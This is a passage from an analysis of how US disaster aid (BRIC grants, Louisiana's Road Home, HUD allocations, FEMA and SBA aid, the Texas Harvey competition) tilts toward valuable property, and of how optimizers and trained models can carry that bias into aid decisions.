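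Rudik and colleagues also tested ways the government could reach its 40 percent target. Moving money evenly from other tracts to disadvantaged ones would reduce funding for the places with the greatest climate risk. Equity would improve, and funding would match risk more closely, if the money moved from the least exposed richer tracts to the most exposed poorer ones.

### BRIC's end and return

BRIC began in 2020, with money that FEMA set aside from disaster aid. Its first four rounds offered $4.8 billion and drew requests for $15.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2025). Even a fair selection process would have had to turn down more than two-thirds of the amount requested.

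Being selected for a grant did not guarantee payment. By the end of December 2025, FEMA had selected projects worth about $4.7 billion but committed only $1 billion. It had committed money to 64 percent of the selected applications, which suggests that FEMA processed smaller awards faster than big construction projects.

FEMA invited applications for another $750 million in January 2025, withdrew the invitation in February and announced on April 4 that it was ending BRIC. It planned to cancel projects whose money it had not yet distributed and to end fully funded projects that had not started construction. After twenty states sued in July, FEMA's acting head told the court that the agency had not ended the program. In August, the judge temporarily stopped the government from spending BRIC's money on anything else.

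In the final ruling, on 11 December 2025, the judge found that the administration had ended BRIC unlawfully and permanently barred it from doing so. But the ruling didn't require FEMA to fund any particular project, and it left the agency free to replace BRIC with another program later.

FEMA reopened BRIC in March 2026 after another court order to restart the program, according to ASFPM's *BRIC Funding Alert*. The new round offered $1 billion, with applications due by 23 July. FEMA (2026) reserved $757 million for the national competition and limited the federal share to $20 million per project. No state or other applicant could receive more than 15 percent of the total, which should prevent a few coastal states from taking nearly all of it again.

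BRIC was still paying out little by that autumn. In October, FEMA (2026) announced just over $2.7 million for BRIC projects, mainly for planning and design, and more than $90 million for over 75 projects under the Hazard Mitigation Grant Program. FEMA also opened a $400 million round of Flood Mitigation Assistance, which accepts applications until 26 February 2027 and requires properties to have federal flood insurance. Another program, Pre-Disaster Mitigation, offered more than $160 million, according to The NonProfit Times' *Cities, Nonprofits Can Apply For Federal Disaster Mitigation Programs* (2026).

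### What BRIC applicants had to show in 2026

A community first had to show that its project was cost-effective and technically feasible, that it matched the local or state hazard plan, and that money was available for the nonfederal share. It also needed a complete description of the work and a detailed budget. FEMA then scored the projects that met these conditions out of 100, as FEMA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities National Competition* (2026) explains:

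| Criterion | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Readiness for construction | 30 |
| Building codes and their enforcement | 20 |
| Risk reduction | 20 |
| Applicant or community new to winning | 15 |
| Plans for carrying out the work | 10 |
| Small, impoverished community | 5 |

Neither a higher benefit-cost ratio nor more valuable buildings earned points. Final decisions also depended on available funding and program priorities, including geographic spread.

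The older scoring gave more direct credit for disadvantage. Miller and colleagues describe two sets of criteria. One, worth 115 points in total, offered 15 points to poor rural communities, and the other, worth 100, offered up to 15 to projects that benefited disadvantaged communities. In 2026, the only credit tied to poverty was 5 points for communities of no more than 3,000 people whose average income was at most 80 percent of the national average. The federal government could also pay up to 90 percent of the cost for those communities.

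The points for readiness could easily outweigh this help. A poor town of 2,000 people with no qualifying building codes would get 5 points for an early design, 15 for never having won a BRIC award and 5 for being small and poor, a total of 25. A city that has won before would get 30 for a nearly finished design and 20 for strong codes, a total of 50. Even if the town got all 30 points available for describing its risk reduction and project management, the city would need only 6 of those 30 to beat it.

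A finished design would give the town another 25 points, but the town would have to find the money for it without knowing whether FEMA would pay any of it back. FEMA dropped phased projects, in which it could fund design work before committing to construction, from the 2026 round. According to FEMA's slides, applicants could include the cost of preparing designs and benefit-cost analyses in their budgets, but FEMA would reimburse only the costs it approved.

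## How recovery aid follows home values and damage estimates

Recovery aid has followed home values most directly in Louisiana, where a program created after Hurricane Katrina limited many repair grants to what the house had been worth before the storm. HUD no longer allows that formula. Current programs mostly look at assessed damage, which favors expensive homes less, and some of the gaps between richer and poorer households have nothing to do with what a home is worth. Three causes are easy to confuse:

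- *Payment set by value.* The price of the home limits what the owner gets, as in Louisiana's program and in buyouts.
- *Need estimated from damage.* A home counts as needing help only if the damage reaches a certain dollar amount, which an expensive home reaches sooner.
- *Screens unrelated to value.* Credit checks, construction standards or the size of a town exclude people whatever their homes are worth.

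### Road Home's grant formula

Hurricanes Katrina and Rita destroyed or severely damaged about 123,000 owner-occupied homes in Louisiana in 2005. The state used HUD money to create Road Home, which had paid 117,744 homeowners almost $8 billion to rebuild by March 2011, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Greater New Orleans Fair Housing Action Center v. HUD* (2011). The state took the home's value before the storm or the cost of rebuilding it, whichever was lower, and subtracted what the owner had already received:

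grant = min(*V*, *R*) − *I*

*V* is the home's value before the storm, *R* is the repair cost, and *I* is the money from insurance and FEMA. The state paid each household at most $150,000 and applied a 30 percent penalty to owners who had no insurance.

Suppose two identical houses each need $140,000 in repairs, and each owner has received $30,000 from insurance. Before the storm, one house would have sold for $200,000 and the other, in a cheaper neighborhood, for $80,000.

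| | Higher-priced area | Lower-priced area |
|---|---|---|
| Repair cost | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Value before the storm | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| Lower of the two | $140,000 | $80,000 |
| Grant after subtracting insurance | $110,000 | $50,000 |
| Left for the owner to pay | $0 | $60,000 |

A New Orleans fair housing group compared two nearly identical brick houses, each with six feet of floodwater and more than $200,000 of damage. The owner in a White neighborhood received $150,000 and the owner in a Black neighborhood received $90,000, the group's director told ProPublica. Shelterforce (2015) describes a family whose house needed $199,461 of repairs. An appraiser put the house's pre-storm value at $62,000, so the program limited the family's aid to that amount.

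To try to close the gap, the state created an additional grant in 2007 for owners earning no more than 80 percent of the area's median income, at first limited to $50,000. With that limit, a low-income owner of the cheaper house in the example would still be $10,000 short. The state removed the limit in October 2009, which would cover the remaining $10,000. An owner earning slightly too much to qualify for the grant would still be $60,000 short.

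Officials used home values mainly to save money. Louisiana wanted at least $14 billion for housing, and Congress and the White House worried about the cost and about corruption in the state. In a separate article on the formula's origins, ProPublica reports that the negotiators settled on pre-storm value to limit federal spending. Don Powell, who coordinated Gulf Coast rebuilding for President Bush, indicated that the negotiators never discussed whether using home values would affect some groups more than others.

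The state could have kept to a tight budget without this formula. In the example, the two grants together cost $160,000. For the same money, the state could have paid each owner $80,000, leaving each $30,000 short. The formula saved money by placing the whole shortfall on the owner of the cheaper house.

### The lawsuit

In November 2008, two fair housing organizations and five Black homeowners sued HUD and the head of the state's recovery agency. They argued that the formula discriminated because Black owners in New Orleans tended to live where similar houses sold for less. One of the homeowners, Almarie Ford, had a house valued at $150,000 with about $297,000 of damage. After subtracting her insurance, the program paid her $3,468.

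In the first ruling, *Greater New Orleans Fair Housing Action Center v. HUD* (2010), Judge Henry Kennedy of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that the discrimination claim "appears to have merit" and that the state had offered no legitimate reason for using home values. But he held that the Constitution's limits on suing states prevented him from ordering more money for people the program had already paid. He later barred the state from using home values in future grants, a ban that by then affected at most 141 Black applicants in New Orleans.

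The appeals court reversed that order in April 2011. It held that the plaintiffs were unlikely to win, for several reasons:

- They had to show that the whole formula hurt Black applicants across the state. Showing that one part of it did, or that it did in one city, was not enough. The deduction for insurance, for example, seemed to favor Black owners, who had less of it.
- Their main evidence was a study of the gap between repair costs and the money each owner had from all sources. The average gap was $39,082 for Black recipients and $30,863 for White ones, but the study predated the removal of the $50,000 limit.
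- The judges called this gap "a completely artificial metric". It depended on the size of the old house, and it made people who had bought insurance look as though the government had favored them.
- Black recipients had received larger grants on average than White recipients.

One of the three judges agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court needed to decide only a narrow issue, because the uncapped grants had made the plaintiffs' evidence outdated. The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, and no court held a trial on the formula.

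The parties settled in mid-2011. The *Settlement Agreement* provided up to $62 million for owners in four parishes (counties) who had not managed to repair their homes and whose homes' pre-storm value had limited their grants. Neither defendant admitted liability. The state had already paid $470 million to 13,361 lower-income owners by removing the $50,000 limit during the lawsuit, much more than the settlement provided. Fewer than 500 people received settlement money, according to ProPublica.

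### Who was left short

More than a decade after the ruling, ProPublica and two Louisiana news organizations analyzed 91,771 Road Home rebuilding grants, including the additional ones. In the poorest parts of New Orleans, where the median income was $15,000 or less, owners had to cover 30 percent of their rebuilding costs after all grants, FEMA aid and insurance, compared with 20 percent where the median was above $75,000. Covering that share would take more than 43 months of the average local salary in the poorest areas and less than eight in the richest.

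The additional grants raised the share of damage covered in lower-income, mostly nonwhite areas of the city from about 51 percent to about 70 percent. The richest areas had 80 percent covered, so the grants closed roughly two-thirds of the gap. But the lower-income, mostly nonwhite areas still did worse than even the poorest White ones. The reporters also found a similar gap between rich and poor neighborhoods statewide, which weakens the appeals court's objection that the plaintiffs had chosen a city that suited their case.

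The court and the reporters could both be right about the grants, because they measured different things. Suppose two houses each need $150,000 of repairs. One owner has $10,000 of insurance and gets a $100,000 grant, and the other has $80,000 of insurance and gets $70,000. The first owner received more from the state but is $40,000 short, while the second can finish the repairs. Road Home's rebuilding grants required recipients to keep the repaired home owner-occupied for at least three years, so the better test of the program seems to be whether they could afford to finish the repairs. The court still had a point about house size, because a shortfall measured in dollars makes the owner of a large house look needier than the owner of a small one.

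Home values explain only part of the gap. The penalty for having no insurance also hurt poorer owners, and the $150,000 limit hurt people with expensive repairs. The average house needed $286,000 of work in Lakeview, which was almost entirely White, and $203,000 in Gentilly Woods, which was more than two-thirds Black. Owners had 83 percent of the cost covered in Lakeview and 73 percent in Gentilly Woods. The average shortfalls were similar, at about $49,000 and $55,000, but Lakeview's residents had higher incomes to pay them with.

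The formula also hurt St. Bernard Parish, a mostly White, working-class area next to New Orleans. ProPublica attributes much of the shortfall there to low property values. A formula that doesn't use race can therefore produce racial gaps in aid in a city where home prices differ by race, as well as gaps between White communities where prices differ by class.

HUD now forbids states from using its disaster recovery grants to compensate homeowners for their losses. States must instead spend the money on approved expenses such as repairs, so a home's value before the disaster no longer limits the owner's grant.

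### How HUD estimates unmet need

HUD divides its recovery money among states and localities before any of it reaches households. It does this by estimating *unmet need*, the repair costs left after insurance and other federal aid. HUD's *Allocations for Community Development Block Grant Disaster Recovery* (2025) explains the method the department used to distribute about $11.9 billion for disasters in 2023 and 2024.

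The estimate starts with FEMA's home inspections. HUD sorts each owner-occupied home by the dollar value of the damage to the building, or by the depth of water on the first floor if that puts it in a higher category:

| Category | Inspected damage | Flood depth | Standard need after a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor-low | Under $3,000 | – | Not counted |
| Minor-high | $3,000–$7,999 | – | Not counted |
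| Major-low | $8,000–$14,999 | 1–3.9 feet | $47,074 |
| Major-high | $15,000–$28,800 | 4–5.9 feet | $57,856 |
| Severe | Over $28,800, or destroyed | 6 feet or more | $64,513 |

The amounts in the last column apply when HUD has too little local data. Otherwise, HUD uses the typical repair cost that SBA loan inspectors found in the same disaster, minus average FEMA and SBA aid. Damage to an owner's belongings can also move a home into a higher category.

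The dollar cutoffs can exclude cheaper homes. Suppose a hurricane's wind does damage equal to 6 percent of building value to the two houses from earlier sections, House A ($400,000) and House B ($100,000). House A has $24,000 of damage, which makes it major-high, and House B has $6,000, which makes it minor-high. If neither family has insurance, House A adds $45,952 to the state's estimated need under HUD's standard amounts for hurricanes, and House B adds nothing.

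The method treats houses much more equally above the cutoffs. Six feet of water puts both houses in the severe category, where each counts for the same amount. Even a foot of water is enough for a cheap house to count, however low the repair bill. HUD also gives mobile homes higher standard amounts, up to $134,834 for severe damage, more than twice the figure for an ordinary flooded house. FEMA's mitigation formula instead gives mobile homes less weight because they cost little to replace. HUD's method therefore favors expensive homes mainly when the damage is moderate and comes from wind or other hazards that leave no water to measure.

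Renters are easier to miss than homeowners. FEMA doesn't inspect the structure of rented homes for this purpose, so HUD uses damage to the tenant's belongings as a proxy for damage to the unit, with a cutoff of $2,000. A tenant who lost everything they owned, worth $1,500, isn't counted unless the home had a foot of water or the inspector judged the damage to be major.

HUD then assumes that landlords have enough insurance unless the tenant's income is below the poverty level or half the area's median, whichever is higher. If that limit is $40,000, a ruined apartment counts as needing aid if the tenant earns $39,000 but not $41,000. This rule favors poorer renters, but it also treats many damaged apartments as though they needed no public help.

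Another cutoff can exclude small places, because HUD counts serious housing need only in counties where it exceeds $10 million or ZIP codes where it reaches $2 million. At $47,074 per home, a county would need more than 200 badly damaged homes to qualify, or about 43 in one ZIP code. A rural county where a flood ruins 30 homes adds nothing to the housing estimate, even if those are most of the homes in a town.

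### FEMA inspections and household grants

FEMA's household grants depend less on a home's value. The agency pays to make a home safe to live in, not to restore it fully, and it caps grants, so expensive homes get no more than cheaper ones once damage reaches the cap. Poorer applicants have still done worse. In FEMA's own analysis of 4.8 million aid registrations from 2014 to 2018, reported in an NPR investigation (Michigan Public, 2021), the poorest renters were 23 percent less likely than higher-income renters to get housing help. The poorest homeowners got about half as much to rebuild as higher-income ones.

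The value of owned homes can't explain the result for renters. The result for owners could have several causes, including lower repair costs for cheaper houses and inspectors approving less of the damage in poor areas. Average payments alone don't show how much each cause contributes.

After Hurricane Dolly struck the Rio Grande Valley in 2008, FEMA denied repair aid to many of the poorest homeowners because its inspectors blamed the damage on how the houses were built, the Texas Observer reports. Many poor families there live in *colonias*, settlements that often lack basic services, in houses they have built themselves over decades. A richer owner with a professionally built house would have been less likely to face that objection. The inspectors were judging construction quality rather than price, but the two often go together.

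An inspector's damage estimate can affect a place twice. Recording $7,000 of damage instead of $9,000 reduces the family's grant and, if there was no flooding, may also remove the home from HUD's count of serious need.

*Assessing social equity of federal disaster aid distribution* (Miao, Davlasheridze and Reilly, 2024) compared six federal programs across about 3,000 counties over roughly two decades. It used rainfall and wind speed to separate the effect of the storm from the effect of how much property was in its path. Programs for individual relief and recovery gave more to counties with lower incomes and greater social vulnerability, while programs that pay state and local governments gave more to better-off counties.

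This is consistent with FEMA's analysis, because a poor county can receive more household aid than a rich one while its poorest families receive less than their neighbors. Miao and colleagues expected the difference between programs because household aid has no cost share and doesn't require a grant writer. If they are right about the reason, local money and staff affect the distribution of aid between counties more than the way each program values a home does.

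### Disaster loans

Grants often fall far short of repair costs, and the main federal help with the rest is an SBA loan. These loans suit people who already have some financial security. They have low interest rates and terms of up to 30 years, but Miao and colleagues note that they require collateral, and the SBA rejects applicants whose credit or income is too low.

Suppose a flood does $40,000 of damage to House B and the family gets a $3,000 grant, slightly more than the recent average. An SBA loan for the other $37,000 would cost about $156 a month at an illustrative interest rate of 3 percent over 30 years. That is nearly 5 percent of the family's $40,000 income, on top of any mortgage and other debts. If the SBA decides the family can't afford this, it won't lend them anything. A family in House A with $160,000 of damage could borrow far more, because the limit for repairs is $500,000.

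Loan size rises with the cost of repairs, so people with expensive homes can borrow more at the subsidized rate. But the credit screen would exclude a poorer family even if its house were identical to a richer family's, so changing how the government values homes wouldn't help that family.

HUD's estimate of unmet need treats SBA loan denials inconsistently. For small businesses, it counts the losses of applicants the SBA denied, including those denied for poor credit or low income before anyone inspected the damage. For homes, it subtracts an average loan amount, adjusted for how many people take loans, so a family the SBA turned down has its counted need reduced by loans that went to other people. This reduction is probably small, since few households take the loans.

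### The Texas mitigation competition

A scoring formula can disadvantage poorer and minority areas without relying on home values, as one did in Texas. HUD gave the state about $4.3 billion after Hurricane Harvey and earlier floods to reduce damage from future disasters. The Texas General Land Office planned to distribute about half of it through a competition among local governments in the areas Harvey had hit. When it announced the first $1 billion in May 2021, neither Houston nor Harris County had won anything for its own projects, though four smaller jurisdictions inside the county won $90 million. The county's residents made up 51 percent of the eligible population but got 9 percent of the money.

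The competition offered up to 105 points. One criterion, worth 10 points, used the market value of property per resident. But HUD's *Letter Finding Noncompliance with Title VI and Section 109* (2022) objected to two other features:

- *The split.* Texas reserved half of the money for 29 counties that HUD had not designated as the most damaged areas. They had only 12 percent of the eligible population, so about $458 per resident was available there, compared with $62 in the areas HUD had designated.
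- *Jurisdiction size.* Up to 10 points depended on the share of a jurisdiction's residents that the project would help. A project for 1,000 people scored 10 points in a town of 1,000 and 1 point in a town of 10,000.

Because of the split, applicants in the less damaged counties could win funding with a score of 65.27, while those in the most damaged areas needed 78. Texas funded 50 of 66 applications from the first group and 30 of 158 from the second. The size rule also made high scores nearly impossible for big cities. The town of Iola got all 10 points for a project that would help its 379 residents, while Houston got less than half a point for one that would help 8,845.

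HUD found that these rules discriminated by race and national origin, because Black and Hispanic residents were more likely to live in the most damaged areas and in large cities. It estimated that without the rules, more than $300 million would have gone to different projects, almost quadrupling the number of Black residents helped and more than doubling the number of Hispanic residents helped. HUD acknowledged that an exact estimate was impossible, partly because different rules would have attracted different applications.

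Using estimated damage would have helped minority communities in Texas. HUD had chosen the most damaged areas by their unmet need, but the state moved money away from them. Replacing damage estimates with another measure doesn't automatically make an allocation fairer.

On 15 January 2025, HUD went further and found that Texas had discriminated intentionally. It referred the case to the Justice Department because of the state's "sustained unwillingness" to correct the problem, according to The Texas Tribune's *Feds refer Texas’ Harvey funding discrimination case to Justice Department* (2025). A month later, under the new administration, HUD withdrew the referral. In January 2026, it reversed both findings and closed the case, The Real Deal (2026) reported.

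HUD's *Letter of Determination and Finding of Compliance* argues that the earlier findings never compared the people who benefited with a suitable benchmark, and that they ignored $750 million Texas later gave directly to Harris County. It also attributes Houston's failure to win funding to the projects the city chose. One would have cost $94 million and helped about 8,400 people, or more than $10,000 per person. Pasadena, a largely Hispanic city in the same county, won with a project costing $959 per person. Even with all 10 points for jurisdiction size, Houston's project would not have won.

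The point about Houston's project is convincing, but it doesn't explain why other applications from the most damaged areas lost to lower-scoring ones elsewhere. HUD's earlier letter estimated that about eight more applications from the most damaged areas would have won in a single competition, including one from Harris County's flood control district. The new letter defends the split by noting that HUD required at least half of the money to go to the most damaged areas and let the state decide where the rest went, but having that discretion doesn't show that Texas used it well.

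The new letter's figures also look less reassuring when broken down by group. They cover 1.5 million people who benefited from three Texas competitions, two of them for earlier floods. About 1 million, or 67 percent, were Hispanic, compared with 36 percent of residents in the eligible counties. Another 216,000, or about 14 percent, were Black, Asian, Native American or from other nonwhite groups, which make up about 20 percent of the eligible population. Minority residents did well overall because Hispanic residents did, so Black residents could still have received less than their share. In their own analysis of the Harvey competition, the complainants found a shortfall for Black residents but none for Hispanic residents.

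Texas Housers (2026), one of the groups that brought the complaint, describes the closure as part of a wider dismantling of civil rights protections. The Texas Tribune found that the state's revised plan for another $1.2 billion also sent disproportionate aid to whiter inland counties with less disaster risk. Harris County is still spending federal Harvey money. *Harris County granted one-year extension to continue Hurricane Harvey projects* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that HUD gave the county's flood projects a final one-year extension in September 2026.

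### The 2026 proposals for household aid

A plan by President Trump's FEMA Review Council would restrict federal aid to the most damaging events. According to an analysis that CBS News covered in June 2026 in *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access*, the plan would limit survivors' access to aid and shift costs to them and to state and local agencies.

The effect on poorer places would depend on how FEMA defined the most damaging events. Miao and colleagues explain that FEMA already considers damage per resident when it advises the president on declaring a major disaster. Suppose storms destroy 100 homes in each of two counties with the same population. Rebuilding costs $400,000 per home in the first county, for a total of $40 million, and $100,000 per home in the second, for a total of $10 million. With a threshold of $20 million, only the first county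 would get federal aid, although both have 100 homeless families. With a threshold based on the number of destroyed homes, either both counties would qualify or neither would.

The council's plan is only advice, but FEMA has already turned down household aid in at least one large case. After the July 2026 floods in Texas, it refused to help residents and told states to lead their own disaster response, according to Foxhall (2026, *FEMA won’t help Texans after July 2026 floods. Here's why*). In October, Governor Greg Abbott was considering an appeal. The refusal fits the council's approach, though it doesn't show that FEMA has formally adopted the plan.

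The refusal could also cost Texas money later. In its 2025 allocation, HUD considered only disasters for which FEMA had approved household aid. If Congress funds recovery from the 2026 floods and HUD keeps that rule, the Texas homes won't count toward unmet need, regardless of their value or flood damage.

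## How optimizers and trained models take over the formula

Software can carry a property-value tilt into aid decisions by four routes, and a repair that works for one may do nothing for another.

- *The formula is the objective.* An optimizer looks for the set of projects that avoids the most dollars of damage.
- *Dollar damage is the training label.* A model learns to predict damage in dollars, and officials treat its predictions as a measure of need.
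- *Past awards are the training label.* A model learns who received money before and recommends similar cases.
- *A language model supplies the objective.* Someone asks a system such as GPT or Claude to divide the money without telling it what to maximize.

The bias toward valuable property predates the software. Soden, Wagenaar and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Ethics, Fairness, and Bias Seriously in Machine Learning*, warned disaster agencies about biased training data, but also pointed out that property values already determined which areas got protection.

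### When the formula is the objective

Suppose a state receives 200 applications to elevate houses, half for copies of House A and half for copies of House B, and can fund 100. At a 7 percent discount rate, House A has a benefit-cost ratio of 2.76 and House B has 0.69, so none of the B houses are eligible. At 3.1 percent, all 200 houses are eligible. If the state then chooses by lottery, it funds about 50 of each. If it ranks the applications by avoided damage, the A houses get all the money.

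Even a small gap between the houses produces this result. If House B were worth $396,000, 1 percent less than House A, and faced the same flood risk, the ranking would still fund 100 A houses and no B houses.

Real houses would face different flood risks, which would change the order. But House B, at its original value of $100,000, would have to lose more than 20 percent of its value in an average year to outrank House A, which loses 5 percent.

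The objective also determines how costly a more even split appears. At 3.1 percent, elevating 100 A houses avoids $38.7 million of damage and elevating 50 of each avoids $24.2 million, so an official who prefers the even split would seem to be wasting $14.5 million. If the objective were to protect as many families as possible, the two plans would tie at 100. They would also tie if the state credited each elevation with FEMA's standard benefit, which is the same for both types of house. Officials would then have to choose on other grounds, such as water depth or family income.

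FEMA has mostly used the ratio as a threshold, so the example describes what could happen if the agency started ranking projects by avoided damage. The Army Corps is closer to the example, because its planners have traditionally looked for the design with the greatest net benefit.

### A cap that leaves cheap houses with no good option

An optimizer's constraints can also depend on what a house is worth. In *Neglecting Uncertainties Biases House-Elevation Decisions to Manage Riverine Flood Risks*, Zarekarizi, Srikrishnan and Keller (2020) searched for the best height to raise houses in Selinsgrove, a river town in rural Pennsylvania. Their main example is a 1,500-square-foot house worth $300,000, with its lowest floor four feet below the level of the 100-year flood. For each height, they added the cost of lifting the house to the present value of the flood damage it would still suffer. The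 total was lowest at 8.8 feet, where it was 59 percent of the house's value, compared with 68 percent if the house was not raised.

They also checked how well each height held up across many possible futures. An outcome was acceptable if it met three conditions:

- The benefit-cost ratio was at least 1.
- The house had at least a 50 percent chance of never flooding during its lifetime.
- The total cost was no more than 75 percent of the house's value.

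The last condition rules out lifting cheap houses. In this model, lifting a 1,500-square-foot house by the minimum practical amount costs about $145,000, whatever the house is worth. For a house of that size worth less than $193,000, that exceeds the cap of 75 percent of its value, even if lifting it prevents all future damage. Not lifting the house is also unacceptable because its chance of never flooding is only 16 percent, so the owner of a $100,000 house has no acceptable option.

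The cap is reasonable for an owner spending their own money, who may not want to put $145,000 into a house worth $100,000. Zarekarizi and colleagues were advising owners and used the cap to compare heights, not to decide who should get a grant. The cap would become unfair if an agency used it to distribute public money, because it would screen out the people least able to pay for the work themselves.

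The study also recommends considering a house's value when deciding how high to raise it. FEMA bases its recommended height on the flood zone and the height of the floor, so its advice is the same for cheap and expensive houses. Zarekarizi and colleagues tested 1,000 hypothetical houses and found that for about 23 percent of them, the cheapest choice was not to elevate, although FEMA would recommend it. Many of these houses were probably cheap for their size, because a higher value increases the benefit of elevating a house but not the cost. Tailoring the advice to a house's value would save money overall and leave more cheap houses unelevated.

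The recommendation can also change with the assumptions. With a single best estimate of flood risk, a fixed discount rate of 4 percent and a house lifetime of 30 years, the same method recommended leaving the example house alone. It recommended 8.8 feet only after the researchers allowed for uncertainty in these figures.

### When dollar damage is the training label

A trained model can predict its label accurately and still send help to the wrong people. The clearest evidence comes from health care, where American hospitals use commercial software to pick patients for programs that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software predicted how much each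 patient's care would cost in the coming year, without using race, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need.

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. In the middle of the risk scale, for example, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified people for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

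This happened because hospitals spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff, the Black share of automatic qualifiers rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

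The researchers then trained new models on the same kind of data and changed only the label. The highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black when the label was total cost and 26.7 percent Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the cost model.

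The software was partly advisory because doctors could also enroll patients themselves, but they corrected little of its bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Choosing the sickest patients within each score group would have raised the share to 26.9 percent. Giving a person the final decision may therefore not correct the bias if that person starts from a biased list.

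Repair cost could play the same role after a flood. If water destroys 40 percent of House A and 40 percent of House B, a perfectly accurate model predicts $160,000 of damage to House A and $40,000 to House B. Deleting income, race and neighborhood from the data wouldn't remove this difference, because it is in the outcome the model learned to predict. An auditor who compared the predictions with the repair bills would find no errors.

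The comparison with health care has limits. Obermeyer and colleagues needed detailed health records to discover that medical costs understated how ill Black patients were, whereas it is already well known that a cheap house costs less to repair. Repair cost is also the right label for some purposes, such as predicting how much a state's repair program will cost. But it would be a mistake to use the same prediction to decide which family to help first.

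### A flood-aid model for Bangladesh

In *Toward Equitable Recovery*, Yesmin and Akter (2025) tried to build a fair model for ranking areas for aid after Bangladesh's 2022 floods. Their data cover 87 upazilas (subdistricts) in 11 districts. The model predicts each area's economic damage in millions of dollars from features such as poverty rate, housing quality, flood depth and damaged roads.

To keep the model from favoring some districts, they used *adversarial debiasing*. One part of the model condenses the data on each area into a summary. Another part uses the summary to predict damage, while a rival part uses it to guess which district the area is in. Training adjusts the summary to make the damage prediction accurate and the guess about the district wrong. In symbols, it minimizes

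*L* = *L*(damage) − *λ* × *L*(district)

*L*(damage) is the error in predicting damage, *L*(district) is the error in guessing the district, and *λ* sets how much weight training gives to hiding the district. When *λ* = 0, the model is trained only to predict damage.

At *λ* = 1, the largest gap between any two districts' average predictions fell by 41.6 percent, from $6.54 million to $3.82 million. The model became slightly less accurate, explaining 78.4 percent of the variation in damage, down from 81.1 percent.

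A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, though. The measure counts every difference between districts as a disparity, even though the floods hit some districts harder than others. In Sunamganj, where 94 percent of the land was under water, damage came to $159.6 million, about 39 percent of the total. Bringing the districts' predictions closer together could mean underestimating the damage there. Yesmin and Akter report that the average error in Sunamganj instead fell by 29.8 percent. But they tested the model on only 17 areas, so the result for a typical district depends on one or two of them.

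The more basic problem is that the label is still in dollars. Suppose floods destroy 1,000 homes in each of two upazilas in the same district, and rebuilding a home costs $5,000 in one and $1,000 in the other. The damage is $5 million in the richer upazila and $1 million in the poorer one. Hiding the district from the model can't reduce this difference, because both upazilas are in the same district. To predict the damage accurately, the model has to tell them apart, and it can still use housing quality to do so.

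The model also does not correct unfairness in past aid. Yesmin and Akter contrast their rankings with historical allocation patterns, but their debiased model and the ordinary one they compare it with both learn from damage estimates, not aid records.

A formula that the researchers apply afterward helps poorer areas more directly. It gives 60 percent of the weight to predicted damage and 40 percent to a vulnerability index. Poverty makes up 30 percent of that index, so it has 12 percent of the total weight, a fifth as much as predicted damage. Officials could at least see and debate these weights.

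Some of the reported figures conflict. Average damage of $8.14 million per area across 87 areas would total about $708 million, but the reported total is $405.5 million. The text describes the model's errors as equal inside and outside the Haor, a flood-prone wetland region, but a table shows a gap of $0.67 million. The 41.6 percent improvement is therefore weak evidence even for the narrow kind of fairness it measures.

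*FairHealth* (Yesmin, 2026) describes a free software library that includes the method and produces a priority ranking with a single command. The library's description reports that Sunamganj moved from 14th to 6th place and had $159.6 million in damage, but that figure is for the whole district. In the original study, the area that moved was a single upazila with $14.2 million in damage. Users could easily miss that the ranking, which is labeled equitable, depends mostly on dollar values.

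### When the model imitates past awards

Training a model on past awards raises a different problem, because the records cover only people whom earlier decisions reached. Researchers use the term *selective labels* for outcomes that are known only for cases someone has already selected.

Suppose two neighborhoods, North and South, each have 100 homes with the same flood damage. North has a good grant writer and sends in 40 applications, while South sends in 5. Officials approve 60 percent from each, so 24 homes in North and 3 in South get money. The officials have treated the two neighborhoods identically, but what a model learns from their decisions depends on which homes are in the data:

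| Training data | Predicted chance of an award in North | Predicted chance of an award in South |
|---|---|---|
| All flooded homes | 24% | 3% |
| Applications only | 60% | 60% |

A model trained on all flooded homes learns to rate homes in South as poor candidates, although the real difference was that few people there applied. A model trained only on applications looks fair, but its training data includes just 5 homes from South, and using it to screen new applications does not help the other 95, whose owners did not apply. South's 5 percent application rate is realistic, since the rate in North Carolina was about 4 percent.

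Using the model can widen the gap. Suppose the state funds the 27 more homes with the highest scores from the model trained on all flooded homes. All 27 are in North. The updated records show 51 awards in North and still only 3 in South, so a model retrained on them will favor North even more. In the doctoral dissertation *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) classifies feedback loops of this kind and explains how they amplify bias over time.

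The model would reproduce whatever pattern was in its training records, which might not be a preference for expensive property. The patterns differ between programs. FEMA's elevation money went heavily to rich or overwhelmingly White communities, while buyouts within a county tended to be in its poorer areas. A model trained on both sets of records could learn to recommend elevations for richer neighborhoods and buyouts for poorer ones, so that richer families stay and poorer families leave, even if no official chose that policy.

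Old records can also reflect rules that no longer apply. A model trained on awards made when the discount rate was 3.1 percent might recommend elevating House B, a project the state would then find ineligible.

One remedy is to look for people who haven't applied. Baumann worked with the human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, on a system that helps staff contact people who may need rental assistance. A disaster agency could similarly use flood maps and damage records to find people who may need aid, which could give the model data on the 95 homes in South.

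### When a language model supplies the objective

An official could also give a language model a stack of applications and ask it to choose among them. Its standard for choosing would come from its training and the wording of the request.

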